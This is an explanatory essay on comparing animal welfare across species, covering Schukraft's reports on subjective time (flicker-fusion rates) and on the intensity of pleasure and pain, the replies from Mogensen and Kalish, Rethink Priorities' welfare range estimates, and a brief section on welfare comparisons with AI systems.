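- Neurological proxies concern how fast signals travel, which depends on how tightly neurons are packed, how quickly signals cross synapses, and how thick and well insulated the nerve fibers are.
- Behavioral proxies concern how fast an animal responds, ideally when it makes a conscious decision. One candidate is the attentional blink: people usually miss the second of two targets about 300 milliseconds apart, though they catch it at 100 or 700.
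- Proxies based on *temporal resolution* concern how often a sense takes in new information. A white-beaked dolphin's hearing has about ten times the resolution of a human's, and a honey bee can separate two smells that arrive 6 milliseconds apart.

Together these proxies rank animals very differently than neuron counts do, and humans don't come first. They may also give different results for the same animal. St. Jules asked whether the fastest sense, the sum of the senses or something else would set an animal's overall rate, and Schukraft had no clear answer.

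Schukraft thought there was about a 70% chance that morally relevant differences exist, meaning that some animals have a rate of experience at least twice as fast as some others for at least half of their waking lives. He expected another hundred hours of reading to change this estimate by no more than ten percentage points, but thought new experiments could push it below 50% or above 90%. If there are differences, he thought they probably span at most two orders of magnitude, with humans near the middle, so few animals would have a rate more than ten times faster or slower than ours.

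Schukraft estimated that songbirds and honey bees experience time at 2 to 10 times the human rate. Songbirds see and hear with fine temporal resolution and have densely packed neurons, and bees have good temporal resolution in both vision and smell. The estimate should be read as conditional on such differences existing, because he also gave a 30% chance that no animals differ even twofold for most of the day.

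### What the flicker rate measures

The proxy with the most data is the *critical flicker-fusion frequency* (CFF), the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Schukraft collected values for 70 species, ranging from about 7 to 200 hertz (flashes per second). About two-thirds of the species had a lower CFF than humans.

| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Relative to a human |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 0.23 |
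| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.2 |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.45 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |
| Pied flycatcher (a songbird) | 146 | 2.43 |
| Honey bee | 200 | 3.33 |

Trout and salmon are close relatives, yet the salmon's figure is more than two and a half times the trout's. Figures also vary within a species. One study gives 24 hertz for adult cuttlefish and 42 for juveniles, and Clinton Haarlem found in a thesis on visual temporal resolution that thresholds differ substantially between people, though each person's is stable over time. Researchers either train animals to respond to flicker or record electrical activity in the retina. Training often gives lower numbers, but it is probably the better method for this purpose because the retina may respond to flashes that the animal doesn't consciously see.

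The case for CFF as a guide to felt time is evolutionary. Fast vision takes energy, so natural selection should favor it only in animals that can act on what they see. If acting well takes a conscious decision, faster experience would help too, so fast vision and fast experience might evolve together. More subjective time would help a ground squirrel that spots a hawk, because it has to judge whether the hawk has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow, and which alarm call to give. Tsetse flies also have very fast vision, but if their behavior is mostly hardwired, they would gain little from extra time to think. Some evidence suggests that fast processing is general, since people need roughly the same gap to tell which of two stimuli came first whether they see, hear or feel them.

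But CFF may not track felt time. Animals might use fast vision only for reflexes. Hummingbirds, for example, probably stabilize their flight without conscious control. CFF can also change while felt time stays the same. In a dim room our CFF falls and a fly looks blurrier, but it doesn't seem to move faster and its buzz keeps the same pitch. Schukraft therefore relied on each species' maximum CFF. If fear really does slow felt time, the falling experiment would also count against CFF. And the brain doesn't seem to have a single mechanism for time, which makes it less likely that one visual measure would track every part of time perception.

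St. Jules thought CFF might at least give a lower bound. If an animal can consciously tell that a light is changing 200 times a second, it would seem to need at least 200 experiences a second. Schukraft thought some bound of this kind was plausible but said only evidence could establish it. A drunk person sees more motion blur, but time doesn't pass differently for them, and it isn't clear that experiences come in countable units.

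Gavin Taylor, who had worked in visual neuroscience, suggested measuring how quickly animals make decisions instead. Bumblebees can take more than ten seconds to choose between options, although he expected their CFF to be above 100 hertz. He proposed comparing how quickly two similar species, one with twice the CFF of the other, choose among lights flickering at the same fractions of each species' CFF. If one species still decided faster, that would suggest a difference in thinking speed separate from the speed of vision.

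### From flicker to a number

Schukraft gave a 45% chance that humans ever experience genuine changes in felt time. If humans do, he thought it 90% likely that species differ in felt time, and if humans don't, 55%. The overall chance that species differ is therefore 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55, or about 71%. If species do differ, he gave a 55% chance that CFF correlates with felt time under ideal conditions, and only 1% under all conditions. Multiplying 0.71 by 0.55 gives his final credence of 0.39, with a 90% interval from 0.33 to 0.45.

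The July report had already given about 40% for animals that live in bright places, rely mainly on vision and behave flexibly. In August, Schukraft defined ideal conditions more narrowly, as comparisons among mammals or birds that are active by day and rely mainly on vision.

Such a credence lowers the estimate for a honey bee. Suppose a bee and a person each feel equally intense pain for a minute. If felt time is proportional to CFF, the bee's minute is equivalent to 200/60, or about 3.3, human minutes. If there is a 40% chance that this is right, and the bee's rate otherwise equals ours, the expected factor falls to 0.4 × 3.3 + 0.6 × 1, or about 1.9.

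Both assumptions are weak. Schukraft warned that twice the CFF need not mean twice the felt time, although Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* suggests that the world might look four times faster to a leatherback turtle, which is the ratio of our CFF to the turtle's (60 to 15). The second assumption is weak because about half of the remaining 60% is the chance that species differ in felt time but CFF doesn't track the difference, in which case the bee's could run much faster or slower than ours. Schukraft's ideal conditions also leave out insects, so 40% is probably too high for a bee. Even the average depends on the unit, as in the two-envelope problem. Counted in bee minutes, a human minute is worth 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.72, which makes a bee minute worth only 1.4 human minutes.

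### Whether felt duration matters at all

Even if biologists found that finches experience the world in slow motion, Mogensen doubts that this would make their pain worse. He agrees that mere beliefs about time don't matter, so someone in pain for six minutes who believes it was five is no better off. If felt duration matters, the experience itself must differ in some way. He argues that this difference doesn't matter in itself on any known account of what it is, if intensity and clock time stay the same.

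He answered Schukraft's argument from intensity in a 2024 forum post, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. We care how intense a burn feels, not how hot the stove is. Likewise, we should care how long the burning sensation lasts, not how long the hand touched the stove. But a clock can time the sensation too. This is a good reply because Schukraft's analogy shows only that the experience matters rather than its cause, not how to measure the experience's length.

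On one account of felt duration, events seem slow when our thoughts speed up relative to them. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use this account to explain why accidents seem to happen in slow motion. Mogensen finds it plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster. Faster thinking might make the pain more intense, for example by adding dread, but then the pain would be worse because of its intensity. The account also fits the animal evidence poorly. It doesn't predict faster vision, so it can't explain how differences in CFF relate to felt time, and nobody has a unit for comparing amounts of thought in a person and a bee.

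Carla Merino-Rajme defends another account, on which experience comes in separate frames and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. There is some evidence for frames, since people watching a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film. Mogensen challenges the seemingly obvious claim that more frames of pain are worse by pointing out that a mind could also have continuous experience with no frames. If that unbroken experience counts as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

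He considers two ways the number of frames could matter. The first is that an animal with finer frames might feel peaks of pain that coarser frames would average out. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain alternates evenly between intensities of 2 and 8. If the animal feels both levels, the average badness is (4 + 64)/2, or 34. If it feels a constant 5 instead, the badness is 25. On this account, finer frames would make no difference to a steady pain, because it has no peaks.

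The other possibility is that frames are short bursts of experience with unconscious gaps between them. If bursts keep their length as they become more frequent, pain fills more of each minute, which is worse, but only until the gaps are closed. With bursts of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 30, closing every gap would make the pain at most four times as bad. A digital mind running a million times faster than ours could suffer a million times as much only if pain filled no more than a millionth of one of our painful minutes. Nobody knows whether the gaps exist or whether the bursts would keep their length. Even if both are true, the pain would be worse because it lasted longer by the clock, so felt duration still wouldn't matter in itself.

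St. Jules replied that frames might have no duration. We would then have to count them instead of adding up their durations, and twice as many frames would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think about more. His argument does have a gap here, though the objection depends on an even more speculative picture of the mind.

### The thoughts that are you

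A 2024 draft by D. Kalish, *The Subject in Subjective Time*, defends felt duration by appealing to the speed of thought. Kalish argues that frames alone can't explain felt time and that extra frames would add only detail. If speeding up the frames but not the rest of the mind made experience run faster, a person would experience a conversation before having it.

Kalish thinks Mogensen's intuition about fast thinking comes from picturing the wrong thoughts. We imagine our mind racing, which seems unimportant. But if we sped up a person's thoughts one at a time, the world would eventually start to look slow to them, and by then we would have sped up the person, not just their thoughts. If welfare matters because it is good or bad *for someone*, we should add it up over the subject's own time rather than clock time. If *E*(*t*) is how good or bad an experience is at time *t*, and *T*′(*t*) is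 the speed at which the subject is running, the total is ∫*E*(*t*)*T*′(*t*)d*t* instead of ∫*E*(*t*)d*t*. For someone running at double speed, *T*′ is 2, and ten minutes of steady pain by the clock count as twenty.

Mogensen responded that we might be our feelings rather than our thoughts. Kalish found this credible and tried another argument. A brain running at half speed takes twice as long to process a given amount of a hormone, but nobody would say it has processed more. Perhaps we should likewise measure experience by how much the mind processes. This shows that clock time is not the only possible measure, but not that pain comes in amounts the way a hormone does. The formula also needs a value of *T*′ for each species, and Mogensen's point about the missing unit applies to it. Kalish admits the case feels incomplete.

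### The same life at two speeds

For many people, the strongest reason to care about felt duration is a thought experiment about computer simulation. Mogensen imagines a complete recording of the brain activity of a woman called Simone, which people use after her death to simulate her life. One run takes decades and another takes less than an hour. If the simulations are conscious, both have the same experiences and neither can tell how fast it is running, so it seems their lives must be equally good.

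Mogensen replies that being unable to tell two experiences apart doesn't make them equally good or bad. To say that the runs are indistinguishable, we have to match moments in one with moments in the other. Matching them by the clock makes the runs different, and matching them by felt time assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If any one-to-one matching is allowed, a perfectly steady one-second pain in a mind with almost no memory would be indistinguishable from a two-second one, because every instant of the first can be paired with an instant of the second that feels exactly the same. But the two-second pain is surely worse. He also rejects the argument that the lives are equal because the computations are. Abstract models of computation leave out time, which he regards as a limitation of the models rather than a discovery about minds.

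A commenter on his post noted that slowing a computer's clock only lengthens the pauses between steps, and compared the pauses to time spent unconscious. If that is right, the two runs could be equally good even if clock time is what counts, because the slow run would have longer pauses but no more experience.

The intuition that felt duration matters is still hard to give up. Kalish would not trade one ordinary second of agony for half a second of the same agony that felt like a million years, even though the half second is shorter by the clock. Mogensen leaves it to those who think felt duration matters to find an account on which it does, and he doesn't claim to have proved that it is irrelevant.

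In the forum post he put the chance of morally relevant differences between species at 10 to 30%, against Schukraft's 70%, though he said his views were not very stable. He was more doubtful than Schukraft that the differences matter morally, but not that animals experience time at different rates. If he accepts a 70% chance that the rates differ, his range implies a chance of about 14 to 43% that the differences matter morally, given that they exist. He concluded that pied flycatchers should get less weight than weighting by felt time would give them, and leatherback turtles more.

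## October 2020 and after: intensity of experience and the later welfare ranges

One pain can be worse than another because it goes on for longer or because it is stronger. In *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, Schukraft (2020) asked whether some kinds of animals can feel stronger pleasures and pains than others. A *valenced experience* is one that feels good or bad, and an animal's *intensity range* covers how strong such experiences can get. Improving a honey bee's life does little good if its worst pain is like stubbing a toe and its greatest pleasure is like eating a decent banana, but it could do a great deal if an ordinary bee pain is worse than the worst human migraine.

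Schukraft distinguished an animal's *possible* range from its species' *characteristic* range, meaning the range of experiences its members commonly have. Suppose pigs and chickens can both reach any intensity from -100 to +100, but pigs commonly stay between -90 and +90 and chickens between -10 and +10. Suppose also that moving an animal one point outside its characteristic range takes ten times the resources of moving it one point inside. Raising a pig from 0 to 20 then takes 20 units of resources, while raising a chicken from 0 to 20 takes 110.

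Schukraft first asked what the evolutionary function of pleasure and pain implies about their intensity. He then asked how intellectual, emotional and social traits might affect that intensity, and finally whether anything in the brain, body or behavior could measure it. Researchers would have to test a measure on humans, who can report what they feel, before extending it to other animals.

### What evolution can rule out

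Pleasure and pain probably evolved because they lead animals to do what helps them survive and reproduce. People born unable to feel pain almost always die young. Schukraft used this to argue against the activist Matt Ball's claim that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling", since such a faint feeling would hardly motivate an insect to do anything. He also argued that feelings that were always overwhelming wouldn't help, because intense pain distracts and can incapacitate.

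Evolution may also have changed how much particular things hurt. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey animals benefit from not showing pain. They may have evolved to hide it better or to feel less of it, and we can't tell which from their behavior. In social species, showing pain can bring help. Rethink Priorities' November 2020 summary mentions the idea that human childbirth may be so painful because the mother's cries bring assistance. Babies' large heads are a more familiar explanation, but marmosets have an even worse fit between head and pelvis. That weakens the familiar explanation without establishing the new one, since a mother could presumably evolve to cry louder without hurting more.

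Commenting on the summary, Michael Plant questioned whether stronger feelings motivate more. He imagined two creatures that are identical except that one feels everything ten times as intensely, and saw no reason why they would behave differently. To survive, a deer only has to fear wolves more than it loves berries. Schukraft had considered this view in October and answered that it would be strange for someone in extreme pain not to want to escape it, and that we would regard someone desperate to avoid mild pain as abnormal. But these examples compare feelings within the human range, so they don't show how that range compares with an insect's.

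In his reply to Plant, Schukraft accepted that motivation might depend on relative intensity. Big differences in absolute intensity would then need some other evolutionary explanation. This concession seriously weakens his case against extremely faint feelings. If only relative intensity affects behavior, natural selection wouldn't obviously favor making an insect's feelings much weaker than a pig's, but it also wouldn't favor keeping them above any minimum.

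Plant suggested that an animal with more decisions to make might need a wider range of pleasure, since an animal with only three levels can't rank many options. Schukraft replied that evolution could instead divide the same range more finely, just as a ruler can have more marks without being longer. He suspected this would be more efficient, at least up to a point. Michael St. Jules thought neurons might represent nearly continuous degrees of feeling by varying how fast they fire, so finer gradations might not require more neurons. Gavin Taylor answered that noise limits how much a neuron can convey. Sense organs often get around this with several neurons, each most sensitive to a different part of the scale, but he wasn't sure that the brain represents feelings this way.

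### Whether more sophisticated minds feel more

Schukraft found that the effect of intelligence on suffering depends on the particular ability and the particular pain. An animal that can remember and anticipate may dread a pain before it starts, and in humans some kinds of anxious anticipation increase sensitivity to pain. But the same ability lets us know that a pain will end. Sahar Akhtar argued that animals without a sense of time can't take comfort in this. She thought animals with a rudimentary sense of time might be worst off, because they could dread pain without being able to foresee its end.

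Understanding the reasons for a pain can also lessen or worsen it. Someone getting a flu shot knows it is for their own good, while a dog at the vet may feel alarm and betrayal as well as the needle. But people judge pains that seem unfair to be more severe, which an animal with no sense of fairness would not do. There is modest evidence that attention matters too. In one experiment, people who were better at ignoring irrelevant information were less sensitive to pain. If many animals can't deliberately shift their attention, similar injuries may hurt them more.

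Simple animals might also need stronger feelings because they learn slowly. If pain teaches an animal what to avoid, a slow learner may need a stronger signal. Schukraft called this "entirely speculative", because learning may depend more on how regularly pain follows an action than on how much it hurts. Short-lived animals may have less need for strong feelings, since they have little use for lessons about long-term survival.

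The role of pain in learning also links its intensity to its felt duration. Suppose an animal learns as much from a pain that feels twice as long as from one that is twice as strong. An animal that experiences time twice as fast could then learn the same lesson from pain half as intense. If evolution reduced the intensity accordingly, the animal's faster experience wouldn't make its pain worse overall, because the lower intensity would cancel out the longer felt duration.

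Schukraft was more willing to generalize about *affective complexity*, the variety and depth of emotions an animal can have. He thought greater complexity generally goes with a wider intensity range. Emotions can add to physical pain, and some may be worse. In a 2011 study, severe depression reduced people's well-being by about 80% on average, nearly twice as much as extreme pain or discomfort. Animals only distantly related to humans also show possible signs of depression. For example, fruit flies eat much less of a sweet reward after days of vibrations they can't control.

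But this doesn't show that the flies feel depressed, and an animal with more kinds of emotion doesn't necessarily have stronger ones. Some physical pains may be so intense that they crowd out every other feeling. If so, emotions would affect how intense ordinary experiences are without making the worst possible experience any worse.

### Measures and conclusions

Schukraft found no good way to measure intensity across species. Researchers can score pain from the facial expressions of rats, rabbits and horses, but they can't compare a rat's score with a horse's. He was more hopeful about gamma oscillations, brain rhythms of about 30 to 150 cycles a second. These vary with how intense people say their pain is, and they also correlate with pain in mice and rats.

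Adam Shriver, who had written about the unpleasantness of pain in humans and other animals, warned that the strength of a pain as a sensation can vary independently of its unpleasantness. For instance, expecting a pain can affect its unpleasantness more than its reported intensity. A brain signal that tracked only the sensation could miss much of the suffering of anxious or depressed animals on farms and in laboratories. Schukraft replied that he had a lot more to think about.

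Schukraft concluded that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity of experience, because mammals share much of the brain circuitry behind pleasure, pain and basic emotions. He thought it unlikely that any species with feelings has only extremely mild ones. It was unclear how mammals compare with other animals. He had put probabilities on his conclusions about the subjective experience of time, but in its November summary Rethink Priorities regretted that he couldn't do the same for intensity.

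The conclusion about mammals is also less secure than the anatomy suggests. Shared circuits are good evidence that other mammals have the same kinds of feelings, but weaker evidence that those feelings are equally strong. A commenter, NunoSempere, thought that metabolism, body size or being prey might make a difference, and suggested sloths as animals that might feel everything mildly.

### Brain size

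St. Jules argued that larger brains might feel more. He imagined copying a person's brain and connecting both brains to the same body. Together they would feel twice as much, but they would also send twice the signal to the body, which would overreact. Evolution could correct this by weakening the feelings, making the body less responsive, or both. With *N* brains, the total intensity would be between 1 and *N* times the original. St. Jules suggested √*N* as a natural middle value, though he called the reasoning very speculative.

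Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, cited 221 million neurons for a red junglefowl, the chicken's wild relative, and 86 billion for a human. On the square-root rule, the bird's feelings would be about 5% as intense as a human's. St. Jules's range would put the figure between 0.26% and 100%. The thought experiment did not persuade Schukraft, who replied that large brains are specialized, not collections of small ones, and that he had found no neuroscience papers suggesting that intensity depends on the number of neurons.

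Schukraft also questioned the opposite idea, explored by Brian Tomasik, that activating a few pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. Tomasik clarified that he meant only that a small brain needs fewer neurons to reach the same intensity relative to itself. He thought the best reason for giving larger brains more weight was that we care more about complex things, much as we might care more about losing a very large painting than a small one. He multiplied the duration and intensity of an experience by how much we care about the brain having it. This third factor works like moral status, so someone could accept that chickens and humans feel equally strongly and still give chickens less weight.

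### The Moral Weight Project

The philosopher Bob Fischer led Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which applied a version of the atomistic method to 11 farmed species. When Rethink Priorities published the resulting estimates in January 2023, it stated two main assumptions. One was the unitarian view, that equal amounts of welfare count equally. The other was hedonism, so only the intensity of good and bad feelings could make one animal's *welfare range* wider than another's.

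A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at a given time. Schukraft had mostly used "capacity for welfare" to mean this, but the project used it to mean the welfare range multiplied by lifespan. If an animal has half a human's welfare range and lives 10 years to a human's 80, its capacity for welfare in the project's sense is a sixteenth of a human's.

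Because nobody can measure intensity across species, the researchers started from three proposed functions of pleasure and pain: representing information, comparing options and helping animals learn. They searched the literature on 11 species for over 100 traits that might show differences in these functions. They scored many traits as present or absent, even ones that vary by degree, such as parental care, because they saw no way to score the degrees without favoring humans. They built several models to turn the results into welfare ranges, dropped some, and combined the rest using simulations.

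The researchers also adjusted the results for the probability that each animal is sentient and for its CFF. They discounted the CFF adjustment using the probabilities Schukraft gave in 2020. The published figures are scaled so that a human is 1.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
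| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

With the adjustments, these figures estimate more than intensity. The CFF adjustment is particularly questionable, because Schukraft held that felt time affects welfare over a period, not at a single moment. He also estimated the probability that CFF tracks felt time only for certain mammals and birds, and nine of the project's 11 species are neither mammals nor birds.

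Rethink Priorities called the figures placeholders and was more confident in some broader judgments, which assume hedonism and that the animals are sentient. It gave a 70% chance that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of two of one another, and a 65% chance that all four are within a factor of ten of the human range. It gave a 60% chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those four. In the table, however, the pig's median is nine times the salmon's, which the researchers attributed largely to a lack of research on fish. They also found it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but kept the result because they knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it.

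To compare animal welfare with human health, the researchers converted changes in welfare into years of healthy human life. Suppose human welfare runs from -50 to 50 and a chicken's from -5 to 5, and that leaving conventional cages moves a hen from -2.5 to -1.25. The gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of a healthy person's 50 points, so each year out of the cage is worth 0.025 years of healthy human life. The result depends on where the chicken's range lies as well as its width. If the range ran from -9 to 1 and the hen again moved from half to a quarter of its minimum, the gain would be 2.25 points, or 0.045 years.

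### What the figures leave out

Apart from the adjustments for sentience and felt time, these figures estimate capacity for welfare at a given time and leave out moral status. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that differences in capacity are moral weights only under certain controversial assumptions. The project's name therefore has the same ambiguity that led Schukraft to avoid the term "moral weight".

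Someone who accepts the hierarchical view would have to adjust the figures again. If a chicken had a tenth of a human's moral status, its median of 0.332 would fall to about 0.033. Rethink Priorities agreed that some discount would be reasonable if the unitarian view were false, but thought the hierarchical view was very hard to defend. A discount would also risk double counting, because the project's traits include a self-concept, which overlaps with self-awareness, one of Kagan's grounds for moral status.

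Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that giving up hedonism would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it. This won't persuade someone who thinks that love, knowledge and achievement matter far more than pleasure.

The project's results became a book, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024), and one chapter shares its title with Schukraft's October report. The book keeps the basic method but revises some of the figures. Fischer still endorses the project's main result, that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than the worst human ones.

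### The case for equal capacity

In *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, Višak (2022) goes further and argues that animals of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive abilities. According to a review by Faria (2024), one of her arguments is evolutionary. Pleasure helps an animal choose among its options, and it is temporary and relative to those options, so Višak infers that different species probably have the same capacity for it.

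Faria uses Schukraft's October report to challenge this, arguing that it would be surprising if animals with such different brains and social lives all felt equally strongly. Faria thinks Višak could reply that pleasure has the same function in every species. Schukraft's mixed findings about cognition are consistent with equal capacity, but his finding about emotional complexity suggests that capacity differs. Plant's thought experiment raises a further problem for Višak, because if only relative intensity affects behavior, natural selection may not favor stronger feelings in one species than in another, but it does not favor equally strong feelings either.

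If Višak is right about capacity, there is less reason to believe in degrees of moral status. If mice have much less capacity for welfare than humans, even a thriving mouse may have less welfare than a struggling human, which would seem to give the mouse a stronger claim to help. Kagan used degrees of moral status partly to avoid this conclusion. If their capacities are equal, the thriving mouse is better off than the human at that moment, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The problem partly returns over whole lives, because Višak accepts that a shorter life has less capacity for welfare. A cat that has the same positive welfare as a human at every moment but lives a shorter life is worse off overall, which might again seem to give it the stronger claim.

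Fischer's book includes a chapter arguing that Višak's arguments for equality fail. But in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer argues that if hedonism is true, it wouldn't be surprising if chickens and humans turned out to have roughly equal welfare ranges. He says we have no way to check our intuitions about how strongly chickens feel, and that irrelevant facts can influence those intuitions. In one experiment, people who learned that humans hunt a certain marsupial for food judged it less capable of suffering than people who didn't. It is also easy to mistake the greater variety of human feelings for greater intensity.

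Fischer returns to a question that Plant and Schukraft had discussed, whether a more sophisticated mind has a wider intensity range. On the *expansion hypothesis* it does, and on the *compression hypothesis* it makes finer distinctions within the same range. One animal might then distinguish 99 grades of pain below the worst and another only three, though their worst pains are equally intense. Fischer offers this as a reason not to dismiss equal welfare ranges in advance, but not as evidence for them. If equal ranges seem to require moving too much money from people to animals, he thinks we should also question utilitarianism, because welfare ranges have no practical implications without a moral theory.

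### Comparisons with AI systems

*Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) examines how we could compare the welfare of humans and other animals with that of AI systems, if AI systems have any. The simple method of scoring every being's worst state as -1 and its best as 1 would be wrong if some beings can feel more intensely than others or have more of some other good. Existing methods for comparing animals rely on physical and evolutionary similarities that an AI system may lack. Fischer and Sebo still think some comparisons may be possible.

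They treat welfare as one factor in a decision, alongside rights, virtues and relationships. Like Schukraft, they therefore separate a being's capacity for welfare from the other reasons that bear on how we should treat it. But these other reasons differ from degrees of moral status. A unitarian can think that we owe more to our own children, or that some beings have rights that others lack, and still hold that equal amounts of welfare count equally.
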